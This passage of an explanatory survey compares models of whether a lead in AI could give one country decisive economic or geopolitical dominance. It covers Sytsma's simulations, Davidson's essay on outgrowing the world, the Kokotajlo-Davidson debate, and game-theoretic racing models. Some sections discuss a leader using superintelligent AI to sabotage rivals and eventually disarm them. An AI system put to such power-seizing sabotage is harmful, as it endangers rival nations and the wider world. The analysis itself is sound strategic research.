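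The head start is the period during which the leader gets extra growth from outside the model, not its lead in calendar time. With average values, three months of this growth puts the leader about 13% ahead in each of the three areas, and 24 months puts it at 2.7 times the follower's level. A follower could need much more or much less than 24 months to close that gap.

If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to have 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. The remaining runs diverge more slowly, and the leader's income in them is on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

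Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) include self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop accounts for 80 of the remaining runs, and the flywheel alone for the other two. Explosive cases take about ten years on average to reach that gap. According to Sytsma's article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the fastest take about three years, and the median for cases without self-reinforcement is about 14.5 years.

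### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew *λ*₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5% of that range is above zero, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs are explosive by assumption. Roughly 78% of those reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. More than half of the runs without self-reinforcement converge.

The overall finding that about half of runs reach a hundredfold gap reflects the choice of range more than any evidence about AI. Readers who disagree with the range can reweight the results. If the chance of self-reinforcing technology were 10% and everything else stayed the same, about 13% of runs would reach that gap, compared with about 70% if the chance were 90%.

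The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on judgement. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software doubles effective compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, an increase of 4.2. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that only a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap between the blocs, because the rest spreads to the follower. That gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. If none of the speed-up spread, the figure would be 2.1, and the logarithm of the technology gap would double about every four months instead of every 17. Sytsma's ten-year result therefore depends partly on the assumption that most of the speed-up spreads.

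However, self-reinforcement in this model never runs out, and *λ*₁ stays positive for 20 years in Sytsma's explosive runs. In the software intelligence explosion described earlier, the leader reaches the limits of software within a year or so and the follower then catches up. A lead is permanent only if self-reinforcement lasts or the leader can turn a brief software advantage into factories, chips or territory before it disappears.

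Income gaps are also an imperfect measure of power because *y* compares output per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead in output per person would be about a 25-fold lead in total output.

### Can the follower stop the lead from growing?

Sytsma reran the extreme cases with the follower intervening once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and the supplies the leader needs to expand. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

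| Policy | Explosive cases averted | Other cases averted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial fails to avert an explosive case, it delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial is more effective if the follower applies it while the gap is still small, when it averts about a quarter of the explosive cases. Sytsma concludes that a weak policy adopted early often works better than a strong one adopted late, and that a government that waits to be certain may act too late.

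The poor results against explosive cases are partly due to the model's assumption that even strong denial lowers *λ*₁ by only 0.06, so a run that starts at 0.30 is still at 0.24 afterwards. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do much better. The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, and it may also be too optimistic because the model assumes that the follower loses nothing by imposing denial and that the leader doesn't retaliate. A real follower with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to cut off anything the leader needs, unless it controlled a scarce material or had allies that made the leader's chips.

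American export controls on China are the reverse of this policy, because the leader restricts the follower. The controls could widen a gap through hardware even if Chinese models kept up. Sytsma also points out that China is good at deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale. China could therefore gain an economic advantage this way without having the best models.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

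In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson finds a similar possibility using a much simpler model. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more labour, which produces more output, and growth may keep getting faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

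Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Its output at time *t* is then

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. With starting outputs of 1 and 0.5, and *k* equal to 1:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 to 1 |

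At time 1 the leader's output would be infinite, so the equation must fail before then. Still, a twofold advantage becomes overwhelming even though both countries follow the same rule.

The follower is always one unit of time behind, reaching an output of 1 at time 1 and 10 at time 1.9. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on a ramp, the lead in time stays the same while the gap, here in output, grows. If the leader's economy was growing at 10% a year at the start, one unit is ten years, so the lead is ten years.

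By the same equation, a leader with a shorter lead would have 1 + *L*/(2*D*) times the follower's output, where *L* is how many months the follower is behind and *D* is how many months the leader's next doubling will take.

| Leader's next doubling takes | Output ratio with a 6-month lead | Output ratio with a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
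| 1 month | 4 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 1 week | 14 to 1 | 53 to 1 |

A six-month lead produces economic dominance only if the whole economy, including factories, eventually doubles in weeks. Until growth gets that fast, the follower's economy remains comparable to the leader's. Davidson thinks such rapid growth is plausible at the limits of technology.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

One of several objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another and had the same AI, they would outgrow it. By the equation, when the rest of the world had grown tenfold, the American economy would have grown by about 43% and its share of world output would have fallen below 5%.

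A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could push the United States above that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Essential steps in making advanced chips are spread across many countries, and to make them alone, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, in which case a leader with more than half of total output would still have more than half.

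Recovering from such a fall takes about 1.6 doublings. That is nearly 50 years at the recent pace of growth, but only 11 days if the economy doubles every week. Davidson concludes that a leader might well accept the loss, or avoid most of it by separating from its trading partners gradually. But his example assumes that the loss is equal on both sides. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and everyone else lost half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output.

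Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology others had developed. A leader that sells robots can't easily stop buyers from taking them apart. Its companies would also have strong reasons to produce abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to make better robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there.

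The leader's government could ban such sales, but a ban would make the country poorer in the short run and might lose business to a competitor. Davidson expects a government to impose one only in unusual circumstances, such as after a coup by a small group that wants world power. He thinks a coalition is most likely to do it, with the United States and its allies extending their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

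Members of such a coalition might worry that they would be excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He adds that a temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

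### Would a six-month lead be enough?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too worried about copying, and the two argued about it after the essay appeared. Kokotajlo repeated that leaks and spying happen at human speed, and he expected them to become rarer once AI did the research. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, a product that took German engineers months to copy would be obsolete by the time they finished.

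Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. They might rent it from an American company or use a Chinese model six months behind, and he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. This is a good answer if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo answered that it wouldn't be in a fast intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's AI speeds up algorithmic progress 100-fold, the AI of a project six months behind hasn't yet matched the best human researchers.

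Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could then mean a gap of about a millionfold in effective compute, and that copying might well be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to end, after which the follower would soon have equally good AI. If robots and factories still had years of growth ahead, the follower could catch up during those years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the world's useful industry before its six-month lead ran out.

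They disagree mainly about how fast factories can double. Suppose the rest of the world's productive capital stays constant while the leader's grows:

| Leader's starting share of the world's capital | Doublings needed to pass half | Lead needed if capital doubles yearly | Doubling time needed with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 19 months | 3.8 months |
| 5% | 4.2 | 4.2 years | 6 weeks |
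| 0.25% | 8.6 | 8.6 years | 3 weeks |

The last row roughly matches Davidson's example in the essay of a company that starts with $1 trillion of capital against the rest of the world's $400 trillion. At the yearly doubling he expected just after AGI, even a country with a quarter of the world's capital would need a lead of more than a year and a half. He later agreed that the relevant speed is the one at the end of the software explosion, which could be much faster, but he would still bet against a single company managing it.

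Kokotajlo went further and argued that even a small country such as Israel might outgrow everyone with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he added that Israel, with only 5% of the world's computing power, would probably lose its lead to the United States, which has more than ten times as much. He meant the example to apply only if Israel somehow reached superintelligence six months early.

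Davidson also doubted that existing companies would cooperate for little in return. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the second-placed country instead. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff or build a replacement. He also expected the leader to sabotage its rivals' projects so that they didn't catch up after six months. Davidson said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might keep others from superintelligence for years. This is a different claim from saying that the leader would outgrow its rivals peacefully, because it relies on sabotage.

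### Models of the decision to race

In the growth models, neither side chooses whether to race, and the follower does little to resist unless the modeller adds a policy. Game theory models these choices directly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one side does, the other does better by sabotaging it.

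As an invented example, suppose each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race and sabotage. If only one races and sabotages, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing then earns a side one more point whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both sides race and get 1 each.

Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse. Shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. In the example, if each side that races adds a risk that lowers both sides' scores by 1.5 points, each side now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Against a rival that holds back, racing gives 2.5 and holding back gives 3. Against a rival that races, racing gives −2 and holding back gives −1.5.

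In another RAND model, states weigh the perceived benefits of being first against perceived risks like these. The model suggests that they will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. In both models, a government's beliefs about a lead affect its behaviour, so a state may race or sabotage because it thinks a six-month lead would be decisive, even if such a lead would achieve little.

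Analysts disagree about how much a lead in AI determines economic and geopolitical outcomes. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which predicts the strategies of superpowers and middle powers, assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues instead that winning the AI race doesn't guarantee any economic or military benefit without a "theory of victory" for turning AI into one, and describes six such theories.

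*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges, but does not model them mathematically. Including losses is useful because in the growth models the leader's AI always works as intended. Sytsma, for instance, assumes that AGI stays under its operators' control.

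### The models side by side

| Model | Unit of lead | What makes it grow | What erodes it | Time scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchester's laws | Effectiveness per unit | Nothing | Enemy numbers | One battle | A force one-third the size needs 9 times the effectiveness to draw under the square law |
| Software intelligence explosion | Effective compute | AI improving AI software | Harder discoveries and the limits of software | Months to years | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
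| Sytsma | Income ratio | Self-improving AI, deployment, reinvestment | Diffusion and scarce hardware | 20 years | About half of runs reach a hundredfold gap |
| Davidson | Share of world output | Output invested in more AI and robots | Trade between rivals, copying | Years, with doublings eventually in weeks | A bloc with over half of output can outgrow the rest if it prevents copying |
| Root | Payoff to each state | Wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes | Sabotage by the other side | Single and repeated rounds | Both sides sabotage, unless shared risks make cooperation worthwhile |

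One model's result can't simply be used as another's input, because each model measures something different. A 100,000-fold gap in effective compute might produce a much smaller gap in income, and neither figure measures the effectiveness per unit used in Lanchester's equations.

Of the five models, only Lanchester's laws describe combat. Root includes sabotage and pre-emptive strikes, but as moves with payoffs rather than as military operations. Sytsma's model lets a rival resist through economic policy but has no alliances or wars. Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, the most obvious response to a country about to outgrow everyone else. Neither his model nor Sytsma's includes nuclear weapons, which Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* treats as the most obvious limit on what a military AGI could achieve.

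Existing economic gaps show how much this omission matters. Sam Winter-Levy gave Davidson the example of North Korea as well as Russia. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, ten times the gap that Sytsma counts as extreme, yet the United States can't dominate North Korea.

Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked nuclear deterrence. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also gain a huge technological lead, and could probably eventually eliminate its rival's second-strike force. If so, outgrowing the world would be a way to pay for the research and weapons for a disarming strike, rather than the peaceful alternative to military dominance he had first presented. The rival could spend the same years adding warheads and hiding them better.
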